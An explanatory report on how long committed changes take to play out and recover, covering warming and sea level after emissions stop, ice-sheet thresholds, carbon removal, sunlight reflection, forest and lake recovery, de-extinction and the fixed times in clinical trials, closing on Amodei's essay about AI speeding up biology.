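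The models simulated 1.1°C to 2.4°C of warming by year 100. After emissions stopped, CO2 fell in all of them while temperature stayed roughly level. How much a given amount of carbon warms the planet is therefore several times more uncertain than how much temperature changes after emissions stop.

### Does it matter how warm the world already is?

The near-zero result seems to hold only up to about 2°C of warming. *Zero Emissions Commitment depends on warming level* describes simulations with the UK Earth System Model in which emissions stopped at warming levels from 1.5°C to 6°C. The commitment stayed near zero up to 2°C, but at higher warming levels it reached 0.2°C to 0.6°C after about 150 years.

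Part of the cause is that land stops absorbing extra carbon at high warming. Another part is arithmetic. The heat that CO2 traps grows with the logarithm of its concentration, approximately

F = 5.35·ln(C/C_0) watts per square metre

where C_0 is the pre-industrial concentration of about 284 parts per million. When land and sea lower the concentration from 400 to 350 parts per million, the trapped heat falls by 0.71 watts per square metre. The same 50 parts taken from 800 reduce it by only 0.35. Natural carbon uptake cools a hot world about half as well, at a time when the ocean has more warming left to deliver.

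One model could be an outlier, so other groups are repeating the test. *The TIPMIP Earth system model experiment protocol* (Jones, Bossert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common design in which every model warms by 2°C per century and emissions stop at 2°C and at 4°C. In early results from several models, Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, found that temperature changed little after emissions stopped at warming of up to 2°C, but most models kept warming when emissions stopped at higher levels. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that at today's 1.3°C, stopping emissions would more or less stop the warming. Ending emissions sooner would therefore have an effect within years, and the benefit of doing so grows as the world warms.

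### The deep ocean and the sea level

Sea level depends on the total heat in the ocean and the total ice on land. Water expands as it warms, so the sea rises for as long as heat flows into the deep ocean, even if the surface temperature stays constant. Deep and bottom waters take centuries to millennia to turn over. According to the 2023 review, thermal expansion alone is expected to add about 0.25 metres for each degree of surface warming after 2,000 years.

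Ice sheets would also keep adding to sea level. Even without further warming, an ice sheet shrinks for as long as it loses more ice through melting and icebergs than it gains from snow. Stokes (2025), a glaciologist at Durham University, puts the present loss from Greenland and Antarctica at about 370 billion tonnes a year, enough to raise the sea by roughly a millimetre a year. Their contribution to sea level has quadrupled since the 1990s.

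The IPCC's 2021 report gives the following ranges for the eventual rise, with low confidence.

| Warming held at | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2–3 m | 6–7 m |
| 2°C | 2–6 m | 8–13 m |

The review's average of about 4 metres of sea-level rise per degree after 2,000 years would mean about 8 metres at 2°C, which is above the IPCC's range. Ice does not melt in proportion to temperature, so a single figure per degree is unreliable at low warming.

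*Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions* (Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) estimates sea level in 2300 under scenarios in which all greenhouse gas emissions drop to zero in a chosen year. Emissions up to 2020 commit the world to about 0.29 metres of rise by 2300, relative to the 1995–2014 average, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41 metres. The table shows the central estimate for later stopping dates.

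| Path before the stop | Stop in 2030 | Stop in 2050 | Stop in 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict cuts | 0.36 m | 0.42 m | 0.44 m |
| Roughly current policies | 0.37 m | 0.58 m | 1.08 m |
| Very high emissions | 0.39 m | 0.76 m | 3.02 m |

The first column hardly varies, since a few years make little difference to the total carbon in the air. By 2090 the gap between the strictest and the highest path is more than two and a half metres. Most of the sea-level rise that people might still cause by 2300 is therefore not yet committed. The likely range for the worst case is wide, from 1.9 to 5.0 metres, because no one yet knows how fast large ice sheets break up. Nauels and colleagues used a fast simplified model, which can only be as accurate as the detailed ice models they tuned it to.

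Sea level will rise unevenly. Around Pacific islands, the rise is expected to be about 10% above the global average, while in Oslo the land is still rebounding from the last ice age, fast enough that local sea level falls in some scenarios.

### Thresholds in the ice

Parts of Antarctica may respond much more strongly than a smooth average suggests. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Its grounding line is where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float. Thicker ice flows across this line faster. If the bed slopes downwards inland, a small retreat moves the line into thicker ice, which speeds up the flow and causes more retreat. This feedback, known as marine ice sheet instability, can continue without further warming once it has started.

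*Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, from February 2026, estimates the warming at which each part of Antarctica passes a tipping point. The lowest thresholds are in West Antarctica, where the basin containing the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers has a threshold below 1°C. With warming held at 1°C indefinitely, the simulated basin eventually lost about 70% of its ice that can raise sea level, enough for a rise of 0.9 metres. Since the world has passed 1.3°C, this loss may already be under way. The simulation shows only the final state, not how long the loss would take, but according to the paper it could take centuries.

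Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, reach a similar conclusion from several kinds of evidence. They argue that even sustained warming of 1.2°C is likely to cause several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries, and that a safe level for ice sheets may be 1°C or lower. Nauels and colleagues' figure of 0.29 metres is smaller partly because their calculation ends in 2300, and much of an ice sheet's response comes later.

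*Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience* estimates that the West Antarctic ice sheet would take 500 to 13,000 years to collapse and Greenland's 1,000 to 15,000 years, with the fastest cases under high emissions. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution* projects that Antarctica would add 0.7 to 6 metres to sea level by 2300 under very high emissions. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's summary of that study, *Today’s Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025), reports that reaching net zero well before 2100 would greatly reduce the later ice loss. Better thinking could help by narrowing these ranges, since a coastal city plans differently for a collapse that takes 500 years than for one that takes 13,000.

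### Taking carbon back out

Natural uptake lowers CO2 at its own pace, but people can also remove CO2 from the air. Global temperature rises by about 1.65°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted, according to the IPCC's best estimate. If removing carbon cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, 0.1°C of cooling would require removing about 61 billion tonnes of carbon, or 220 billion tonnes of CO2. This is more than five years of emissions at the present rate.

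In the removal branch of *flat10MIP*, the reverse roughly held. Once simulated removals equalled earlier emissions, the models' temperatures were between 0.7°C below and 0.5°C above the pre-industrial level. As the concentration in the air fell, the ocean released some of the carbon it had absorbed but kept 100 to 200 billion tonnes. The fast, simplified models that climate policy often relies on tended to cool more easily under removal than the full models did.

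The scale of carbon removal limits how quickly it can be done. In *flat10MIP*, removal reaches 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, as much as today's emissions. Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2025) write in *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* that almost all present removal comes from planting trees, and that machines that capture CO2 directly from the air are still too expensive. Their scenarios also limit how quickly each method can grow from one year to the next, to allow time for building equipment and infrastructure.

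Capture from the air also needs energy, and physics sets a floor. CO2 makes up about 420 of every million molecules in air, and the least work needed to separate one mole of it is

W = R·T·ln(1/0.00042) ≈ 19 kilojoules

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin, about 298. This comes to roughly 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. For 220 billion tonnes, the minimum is about 27,000 terawatt-hours, most of the electricity that the world generates in a year. Existing machines use more than ten times the minimum, much of it as heat. Superior engineering could close most of that gap but could not go below the floor.

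Some methods avoid the energy floor. Certain crushed rocks react with CO2 without any energy input, and adding alkaline minerals to seawater lets the ocean absorb more CO2. Both methods require mining, grinding and moving rock, on the order of a tonne or more for each tonne of CO2. The number of mines, mills and ships limits them, and intelligence and money can increase that number, although this takes time.

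Removing CO2 also does much less to limit sea-level rise than to cool the surface. *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation* (Smith, Bilge and colleagues, 2026) describes overshoot simulations in which warming stopped, emissions stayed at zero for 50 years, and CO2 removal then cooled the planet. Ocean expansion and ice loss from Greenland kept raising the sea throughout, at rates that declined only slowly over centuries. *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries* (Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues, 2026) calculates that stabilising sea level and permafrost thaw at the lowest attainable levels would require the world to remove more CO2 than it emits until well after the 23rd century.

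### Reflecting sunlight

Aircraft could cool the surface quickly, without removing carbon dioxide, by spreading fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the global average temperature fell by up to about half a degree within two years. This method avoids the slowness of carbon removal because it acts on incoming sunlight instead of outgoing heat.

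The speed comes from the small heat capacity of the upper ocean. In the kind of two-layer model that Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues used, the surface layer has a time constant of

τ_fast ≈ C/(λ + γ)

where C is its heat capacity, λ is the extra heat it sends to space for each degree of warming, and γ is the heat it passes to the deep ocean for each degree of difference between the layers. With C = 8, λ = 1.2 and γ = 0.7, all inside the ranges they consider typical, τ_fast is about four years.

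The same short time constant makes a sudden stop dangerous. Suppose particles offset 2 watts per square metre, a little over half the effect of doubling CO2, and then a war or an economic collapse stops the flights. The particles fall out within a year or two. The surface then warms by 2/(1.2 + 0.7), or about 1.05°C, before the deep ocean has responded much, and 63% of this warming, or 0.66°C, comes in the first four years or so. At the present rate of about 2°C per century, that much warming takes 33 years, so plants, animals and farmers would have to adapt about eight times faster than they do now.

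Anyone who starts reflecting sunlight must therefore continue until the CO2 has gone. Without CO2 removal, that takes a very long time. In the fits by Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, the slowest carbon uptake has a time constant of roughly 300 years, and around a tenth of the emitted CO2 stays in the air more or less permanently. Reflection makes more sense as a temporary measure while removal catches up, but people would still depend on both.

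Reflecting sunlight also doesn't remove CO2, so it doesn't prevent the gas from dissolving in seawater and forming an acid that makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build skeletons and shells. Reflective's *Earth system response*, part of a research roadmap on sunlight reflection, expects the particles to reduce surface melting in Greenland. In Antarctica they might do harm, because less snow falls on the ice sheet when the atmosphere is cooler. Warm seawater melts much of West Antarctica's ice from below, and the particles would probably reduce this melting less. The method cools the surface first, and the surface has less warming still to come than any other part of the climate.

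### Can lost ice come back?

Some parts of the climate recover well after an overshoot. In the simulations by Smith and colleagues, Arctic sea ice and the yearly balance of snowfall and melting on Greenland's surface both returned towards their earlier levels as the planet cooled. Antarctic sea ice kept declining while emissions were at zero and did not simply grow back under cooling. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, found that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north weakened as the world warmed but recovered promptly when it cooled, even from states that other researchers would classify as collapsed. But in the same simulations, Greenland's ice loss accelerated with warming, continued while the temperature was stable, and slowed only when the planet cooled.

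An ice sheet that has shrunk far enough may not regrow in the old climate. As ice melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* describes simulations of up to 100,000 years in a climate close to the pre-industrial one. Depending on its starting size, the ice sheet settled in one of four steady states. One was its pre-industrial size, about 2.9 million cubic kilometres, which would raise the sea by about seven metres if it all melted. The others were 50%, 30% and 20% as large. If warming pushed Greenland into one of the smaller states, bringing the temperature back down would not restore it unless people made the climate colder than it was before industry began.

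Antarctic ice loss can similarly outlast the warming that triggers it. ICCI's *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* (2026) summarises simulations in which researchers strongly warmed the water around the continent and then removed the warming. The water could cool within a few decades, but 14 major ice streams kept retreating for centuries.

Even in a cold enough climate, an ice sheet can regrow no faster than snow falls on it. Snow adds very roughly 700 billion tonnes a year to Greenland. If none of it melted or flowed into the sea, replacing the whole ice sheet would take about 3,800 years. Regrowth would actually take longer, because an ice sheet always loses some ice at its edges. According to Polar Journal, Robert DeConto, who worked with Stokes, said that ice sheets would need hundreds to perhaps thousands of years to recover even at pre-industrial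 temperatures, and that some parts may not return until the next ice age.

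## How long do damaged ecosystems take to recover?

An ecosystem is the living things of a place together with their soil, water and air. Like the climate, it has fast parts and slow parts, so any single recovery time describes only one of them. For example, when farmers abandon a cleared field in the tropics, forest often grows back without help. Within ten years the soil may be almost as rich as the soil under old forest, but the mix of tree species would still be noticeably different after a century.

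### Fast soil, slow species

*Multidimensional tropical forest recovery* (Poorter, Craven and colleagues, 2021) combines measurements of 226,343 woody stems from 2,275 plots at 77 sites in lowland Latin America and West Africa. Few ecologists have monitored one field for a century, so the team compared plots that farmers had abandoned at different times, using the older plots at each site to estimate how the younger ones would develop. For each of 12 forest attributes, they fitted an exponential return to the old-growth level, the same curve as the relaxation formula, and calculated when the attribute would reach 90% of that level.

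| Attribute | Share of old-growth level after 20 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Soil (carbon, nitrogen, density) | 98–100% | 1–9 years |
| Plant functioning (wood density, leaf type, nitrogen fixing) | 82–100% | 3–27 years |
| Number of tree species | 78% | 37 years |
| Structure (tree size, variety of sizes, total biomass) | 33–83% | 27–119 years |
| Species composition (which species, and how common each is) | 33% | 120 years |

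Recovery times differ partly because attributes start at different levels. An attribute that starts from nothing needs 2.3 time constants to reach 90%, while one that starts at 80% needs only 0.7. Farming had left the soil at 62–90% of its old-growth level, whereas species composition started close to zero. Composition also has a long time constant, about 52 years, given that it takes 120 years to reach 90%. That would put it at 32% after 20 years, almost exactly what the team found.

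Species composition recovers slowly because it depends on a chain of biological steps. Seeds of the old-growth species have to arrive, often inside birds or mammals. Shade-tolerant seedlings then have to establish themselves, and the fast-growing pioneer trees above them have to die, which takes decades to centuries.

These times apply to favourable cases. Most of the fields had seen light or moderate use, and recovery needs enough forest nearby to supply seeds. The estimates also depend on method. The same group, using 43 sites and a different model, had earlier estimated that biomass takes about 70 years to recover.

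Other studies suggest that 120 years may be too short for species composition to recover. *Incomplete recovery of tree community composition and rare species after 120 years* describes eight one-hectare plots in Panama, aged 40 to 120 years, and five plots of old growth. Tree diversity had recovered by 40 years and structure by 90, but even at 120 years, rare species were missing and old-growth specialists were scarce. Where one long-lived pioneer species had taken over early, it delayed recovery well past a century. *Regenerating forests around Taï National Park sustain biodiversity despite constrained floristic recovery* (2026) also found that diversity recovered faster than composition, this time in Côte d'Ivoire. Diversity reached about 75% of its final level within 40 years, while composition needed more than 40 years to recover about halfway. The estimate for composition was so uncertain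 that composition might barely be recovering.

### Extinctions that have not happened yet

Clearing part of a forest also causes species losses in the part that remains. Over decades or centuries, small, isolated populations die out one after another from bad seasons, disease or a lack of mates. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for the species that a patch still holds but will eventually lose. These losses are a form of committed change, but each becomes irreversible only when the last individuals die.

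The usual way to estimate the debt starts from the species-area relation:

S = c·A^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to surveys. According to Newmark, Jenkins and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted habitat restoration can reduce extinction rates in fragmented forests*, z usually lies between 0.1 and 0.2 for sample areas inside a larger forest. For islands it is often above 0.25, because small isolated places hold far fewer species.

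Suppose a forest of 100,000 hectares has 200 species of birds, and loggers clear everything except one block of 10,000 hectares. Just after the clearing, the block has as many species as any piece of the old forest that size. With a species-area exponent of z = 0.15, that is 200·0.1^0.15, or about 142 species. But farmland now isolates the block, so z rises to 0.3 and the block can support only 200·0.1^0.3, or about 100 species. Roughly 40 of the species still living there cannot persist in the long term.

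Newmark and colleagues also estimated how fast tropical birds disappear from such blocks. They assumed a curve on which losses slow down over time:

S(t) = S_0/(1 + t/T), with T = 4.71·A^0.60

Here A is in hectares and T is the half-life, the number of years until half the species are gone. The block in the example has a half-life of about 1,180 years and would lose about six species in the first 50 years and all 40 in about 490. A 100-hectare fragment has a half-life of only 75 years and would lose 40% of its species in the first 50.

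Barro Colorado Island in Panama provides a rare direct measurement of how long an isolated forest keeps losing species. It was a hilltop until 1914, when the Panama Canal's new lake cut it off from the surrounding forest. It has been well protected since then, and skilled ornithologists have surveyed it for about 90 years. In *Erosion of tropical bird diversity over a century* (2021), Curtis, Robinson and colleagues report that 62 of its 228 original bird species have gone. About half of these losses came after 1970, more than 50 years after the island was isolated, and the team expects about 12 more within two decades. Some of the lost birds needed open land and left as the forest matured. Of the 165 species that live only in forest, 22% have gone, close to the 21% that Newmark and colleagues' formula gives for an island of 1,562 hectares after 106 years. This agreement is weaker evidence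 than it looks, because the 14 bird studies behind the formula may include this island.

Estimates of how quickly species disappear after habitat loss vary widely. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) used 385 observations from 43 studies and found a half-life of 351 years for birds in a 1,000-hectare patch, with the first loss in under ten years. *Predicting bird extinctions following tropical deforestation* (Brooks, 1998) put the half-life at about 50 years for patches of the same size in Kenya. The total time also depends on the shape of the decay curve. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (2025) calculates that with a half-life of 50 years and exponential decay, 99% of the debt is gone after 332 years. On Newmark and colleagues' curve, reaching 99% with the same half-life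 would take 4,950 years.

Some ecologists doubt that extinction debts are as large as these methods suggest. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) argues that using the species-area curve in reverse exaggerates losses, because a survey can count a species after finding one individual, but clearing has to remove every individual to eliminate it. *Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments* followed forest patches in Brazil for 25 years after their isolation and found that they were unlikely to lose more species overall. But forest was regrowing around those patches, which lets birds move between them again. The counts from Barro Colorado don't rely on the curve, and water still surrounds the island.

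### When restoring the old conditions is not enough

Unlike a regrowing forest, some ecosystems do not head back towards their old state once the disturbance ends. An ecosystem with hysteresis changes state when conditions pass one level but changes back only when they pass a different one, so returning conditions to what they were just before the change leaves it in the new state.

Shallow lakes are the standard example. Fertiliser and sewage bring in phosphorus, which feeds algae, and at some point a clear lake full of underwater plants turns cloudy and green. Scheffer (2001) explains in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that the lake stays cloudy because too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants to hold the mud in place, waves and bottom-feeding fish keep stirring it up. Fish also eat most of the zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, because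 they no longer have plants to hide in. In a clear lake, plants keep the water clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients and sheltering the zooplankton. The mud also stores phosphorus from the polluted years and can keep releasing it for a decade or more.

A textbook equation shows how such a feedback separates the two thresholds. Let x be the phosphorus in the water, a the inflow, and b the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, all in scaled units:

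dx/dt = a − b·x + x²/(1 + x²)

The last term is release from the mud, which is small in clean water and rises steeply as the water gets richer in nutrients. With b = 0.55, a clean lake turns cloudy when the inflow exceeds 0.083, but a cloudy lake clears only when the inflow drops below 0.047, a cut of 43%. With b = 0.52, the two thresholds are 0.074 and 0.020, so the inflow must fall by 73%. If b is below 0.5, a cloudy lake stays cloudy even with no inflow. A small difference in how fast water flushes through a lake can therefore determine whether even a large cut in inflow will clear it.

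Detailed lake models behave similarly. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* reports that in the Dutch model PCLake, lakes turn cloudy at a much higher nutrient load than the one at which they clear. Real lakes can recover more gradually. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* reports that in simulations of Lake Hinge in Denmark, each cut in phosphorus brought some improvement, as it had in several other Danish lakes. The model still showed hysteresis, but the lake switched less suddenly than in earlier versions. One likely reason is depth, because a model with a single depth makes the whole lake switch at once, while in a real lake plants can return to the shallows first.

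Understanding what keeps a lake cloudy can reveal a faster way to clear it. Between the two thresholds, a large enough disturbance can move the lake from one state to the other. Lake managers therefore sometimes net out large numbers of fish, so that the mud settles, the grazers multiply and light reaches the bottom. Removing the fish takes a season or two, much less time than waiting for the mud to run out of phosphorus. But the lake goes cloudy again if the inflow is still above the upper threshold.

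### Does planting beat leaving land alone?

*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* combined 400 studies of recovery from large disturbances such as oil spills, farming and logging. It found that ecosystems rarely recovered completely and that recovery slowed with time. Sites where people planted trees or reseeded land recovered no faster or more completely than sites where people only ended the disturbance, which suggests that a lack of human effort is not the main limit on recovery.

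*A global review of past land use, climate, and active vs. passive restoration effects on forest recovery* covered 166 forest studies and reported a similar result for farmland, where planting trees brought no consistent gain. Former mines, however, recovered rapidly. People nearly always restored them actively, by planting and by improving the soil or reshaping the ground.

The comparison is hard to interpret because restorers tend to plant where forest is failing to return and leave alone the land where it is returning by itself. Equal results could then mean that planting helped the worse sites catch up. Díaz-García, López-Barrera and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the success of active and passive restoration*, note that few studies make adequate comparisons, and the synthesis of 400 studies includes the same warning.

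Paired plots reduce the problem. *The road to recovery* compared planted and naturally regrowing plots in tropical and subtropical Asia about 20 years after the disturbance. On average, the planted plots had 3 times as much carbon above ground and 1.4 times as many tree species, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 38 pairs of plots from six studies, the carbon result is compatible with anything from 18% less to 11 times more in the planted plots, so planting could still have a large benefit.

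The findings are consistent if planting helps mainly where something blocks regrowth. Poorter and colleagues describe places where invasive grasses or ferns smother seedlings, or where no old forest is left to supply seeds. Weeding and planting can restart regrowth there. They help less on an ordinary abandoned field, where trees are already growing about as fast as they can.

### What better planning could add

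Newmark and colleagues' plan for the Eastern Arc Mountains of Tanzania shows how much choosing the right sites can achieve. They looked for the narrowest gaps between the largest forest fragments. Regrowing 8,134 hectares in those gaps would join 42 fragments into nine blocks totaling 316,663 hectares, or about 39 hectares connected for each one regrown. The half-life of the bird communities would become 6.8 times as long on average, for less than $21 million. An AI system with good maps could look for such gaps worldwide in days.

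The forest corridors would still have to grow. A diverse, well-structured forest takes 10 to 40 years to regenerate, but the plan's estimate of the time to the first extinction in an average fragment is about seven years. Some animals don't need to wait that long, though. In Brazil's Atlantic Forest, golden lion tamarins and pumas already use corridors less than ten years old. It is unknown whether the most vulnerable understorey birds would do the same, and researchers can find out only by watching young corridors.

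A better choice of species could shorten the slowest part of forest recovery, because some of the delay comes from seeds that never arrive. Planting rare, shade-tolerant species under young pioneers would remove the wait for seeds, and thinning a pioneer that has taken over might save more decades. The planted trees would still need their usual time to reach the canopy, so these measures might cut the wait from several centuries to about one, but probably not to 20 years.

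Cheaper planting, such as with robots or drones, would allow more land to be restored at once, but no forest would age any faster. Protecting forest that is already regrowing brings quicker gains. Regrowth covers as much as 28% of the American tropics, and owners often clear it again. Poorter and colleagues estimate that protecting a 20-year-old forest for another 20 years raises its biomass, number of species and similarity to old growth by 15 to 22 percentage points.

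Coral breeders try to speed up adaptation to the warming that past emissions have already caused. They cross colonies that survived heatwaves and keep the offspring that cope best. In July 2025, researchers from the University of Miami and their partners planted young elkhorn corals, crossed from Florida parents and parents from warmer water off Honduras, on a reef off Miami. The researchers can test how well these crosses survive a hot summer only once a year.

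Many reef corals spawn only once a year, and even fast-growing branching species need roughly three to five years to reach breeding age. Aquariums can remove the annual wait by imitating moonlight and the seasons so that different tanks spawn in different months. AI might predict heat tolerance from a larva's DNA, so that breeders could find the best corals without raising and heating every one. Each generation would then bring a larger improvement. But at four years per generation, five generations still take 20 years, and the offspring then have to spread over reefs that grow slowly.

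### Bringing back extinct species

Extinction seems the clearest case of irreversible loss, and the American company Colossal Biosciences is trying to reverse it. In April 2025 it unveiled three "dire wolf" pups, named after a large wolf that died out roughly 10,000 years ago. *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that two more were born, on 18 September and 30 October 2026. All five are grey wolves. Colossal read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, made 20 edits in 14 genes of grey wolf cells, and cloned the cells to produce embryos, which domestic dogs carried. According to *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals*, a February 2026 review, the company had not yet published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

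Learning more has so far lengthened Colossal's schedule for reviving the woolly mammoth. The company planned a birth in 2028 and now expects one in the early 2030s, as Kluger (2026) reports in *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*. It first thought it needed to edit about 60 genes, but the number is now about 150 and rising.

AI helps most with reading old DNA. Scientists have only one complete dodo genome, so they cannot tell which of its features all dodos shared. Colossal's GenoMorph system learned from more than 70 living bird species how DNA controls the shape of skulls and beaks. KSL's *US company announces progress toward resurrecting the extinct dodo* (2026) reports that GenoMorph narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible changes to about 2,300 candidates, which laboratory workers are now testing. The next step is to edit cells of the Nicobar pigeon, the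 dodo's closest living relative, and get the birds to pass the changes to their young. Colossal keeps 36 of these pigeons. In *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo*, Kluger (2026) suggests the early 2030s for a living bird, although the company gave no date in its October announcement.

Even with perfect gene editing, revived animals would still have to grow up and breed. An elephant is pregnant for about 22 months, compared with nine weeks for a dog, and takes ten years or more to mature. Elephant herds grow by at most about 7% a year. Even at that rate, ten mammoths would take 68 years to become a thousand. Cloning more calves would speed this up, but each one would occupy a surrogate elephant for almost two years unless someone builds an artificial womb.

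It is also doubtful whether the result would be the lost species. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, argue that a species is a line of descent with its own history and variety, and that editing a living relative rebuilds only selected traits. Dire wolves split from the ancestors of grey wolves about 5.7 million years ago, so 20 edits cover very little of the difference. An edited animal might still fill a similar role in an ecosystem, which would be enough if the goal is to restore grazing or seed dispersal.

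Davinack and Daniels treat frozen cells and embryos as a separate case because they come directly from the lost population. A clone from such a cell would continue that population's lineage, but with only a small part of its genetic variety. Conservationists can collect cells from rare animals in an afternoon, but only while the animals are alive.

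## Which parts of testing a medicine take a fixed time?

A clinical trial tests a medicine in people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to receive either the medicine or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment), and compare the two groups' outcomes. Companies normally run trials in three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) describes using figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 measures benefits and side effects in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

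Even at the long end, these phases add up to only about seven years, but the median time in clinical development reached 10 years in 2025. That figure comes from *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The median in 2024 was 8.9 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

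No trial is running for part of that time. Drug Store News' *IQVIA 2025 report sizes trends, new drug launches, other areas* put the gaps between trials at 17 months of a typical programme. These gaps have since grown by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

### The steps of a trial

| Step | Would faster thinking shorten it? | Would money shorten it? | What still takes time |
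|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes, a lot | A little | Almost nothing |
| Approval to start | Only if the reviewers use it | Yes, with more reviewers | Nothing physical |
| Recruitment | Somewhat, by finding suitable patients | Yes, with more hospitals | Waiting for patients, if the disease is rare |
| Dosing | Somewhat, by choosing better doses | Hardly | The body's response to the drug |
| Follow-up | Only through stronger drugs or earlier measurements | Partly, with more participants | The appearance of the disease or side effect |
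| Analysis | Yes, a lot | A little | Almost nothing |

Before a trial starts, an ethics committee checks that the trial protects its volunteers. *Establishing a Clinical Trial Quality Team in a Comprehensive Cancer Center* gives the time between the committee's discussion and its approval for 11 studies at one cancer centre. The median was 56 days, and the range was 0 to 137 days. An approval on the same day suggests that no physical process sets the pace.

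Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, and Applied Clinical Trials reports that IQVIA sees recruitment as the best opportunity to speed up trials. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, and with more money a trial can run at more hospitals. But if 4,000 people a year develop a disease and one in ten of them joins, finding 600 participants takes 18 months. Better recruiting could raise the share who join, but not the number who develop the disease.

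In phase 1, doctors give a low dose to a few volunteers, watch for side effects, and then give a higher dose to the next few. Six dose levels with a four-week wait after each take 24 weeks. Doctors could skip some of the levels if they could better predict the right dose.

Drugs also need time to build up in the body. If the body clears half of a drug every 30 days, steady doses take about 130 days to bring it to 95% of its final level. A large first dose reaches that level sooner, as the relaxation formula implies, but doctors can give one only if that much of the drug is safe.

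### How many events does a trial need?

Many trials count events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths. The precision of such a trial depends mostly on how many events occur, because participants who stay well add little information about the difference between the groups. Researchers express that difference as a hazard ratio (HR), the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. A drug that cuts the rate by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8.

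Suppose the groups are equal in size and d events occur in total, about half of them in each group. The logarithm of a count of n events has a variance of roughly 1/n, so the variance of ln HR is about 2/d + 2/d = 4/d, and its standard error is 2/√d. The trial can detect the drug's effect reliably if ln HR lies far enough from zero, measured in standard errors:

|ln HR| = (z_α + z_β)·2/√d

Here z_α is 1.96, which limits false positives to 5% when the drug has no effect, counting errors in both directions. The other term, z_β, is 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. Solving for d gives the number of events:

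d = 4(z_α + z_β)²/(ln HR)²

The statistician David Schoenfeld published this formula in the early 1980s. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of untreated people have an event each year and that the trial follows everyone for three years.

| Cut in the event rate | Events needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,829 | about 50,000 |
| 20% | 631 | about 11,700 |
| 30% | 247 | about 4,800 |
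| 50% | 66 | about 1,500 |
| 80% | 13 | about 360 |

The formula is only a rough guide when there are very few events, but it implies that a trial of a drug that halves the event rate needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts the rate by a fifth. Designing stronger drugs is therefore one way greater intelligence can shorten follow-up.

A company can also shorten a trial by paying for more participants, because events then accumulate faster. Detecting a 20% cut in events takes about 35,000 person-years of follow-up, which could mean following 7,000 people for five years or 35,000 people for one.

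Enrolling more participants can shorten a trial only if the drug's effect begins soon after the first dose. If a drug stops the first stage of a disease whose symptoms appear five years later, it cannot help anyone who falls ill in the first year of the trial, because they passed that stage before the trial began. A one-year trial would find no benefit, whether it had 35,000 participants or a million.

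Side effects can also take years to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, physicians linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who mostly fell ill in their teens or early twenties. No five-year trial, however large, could have found this, although animal tests might have given a warning.

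Enrolling more people helps detect side effects that are rare but appear quickly. If a drug harms one person in 10,000 within a month, a trial must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of at least one case, which would appear within a month of treatment.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for much faster medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects such AI to make a substantial difference, but not to transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time.

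His framework is the "marginal returns to intelligence", which are low wherever something else limits progress in a field. In biology, he sees the main limits as the speed of the physical world, the shortage of good data, and the complexity of living things. He expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals.

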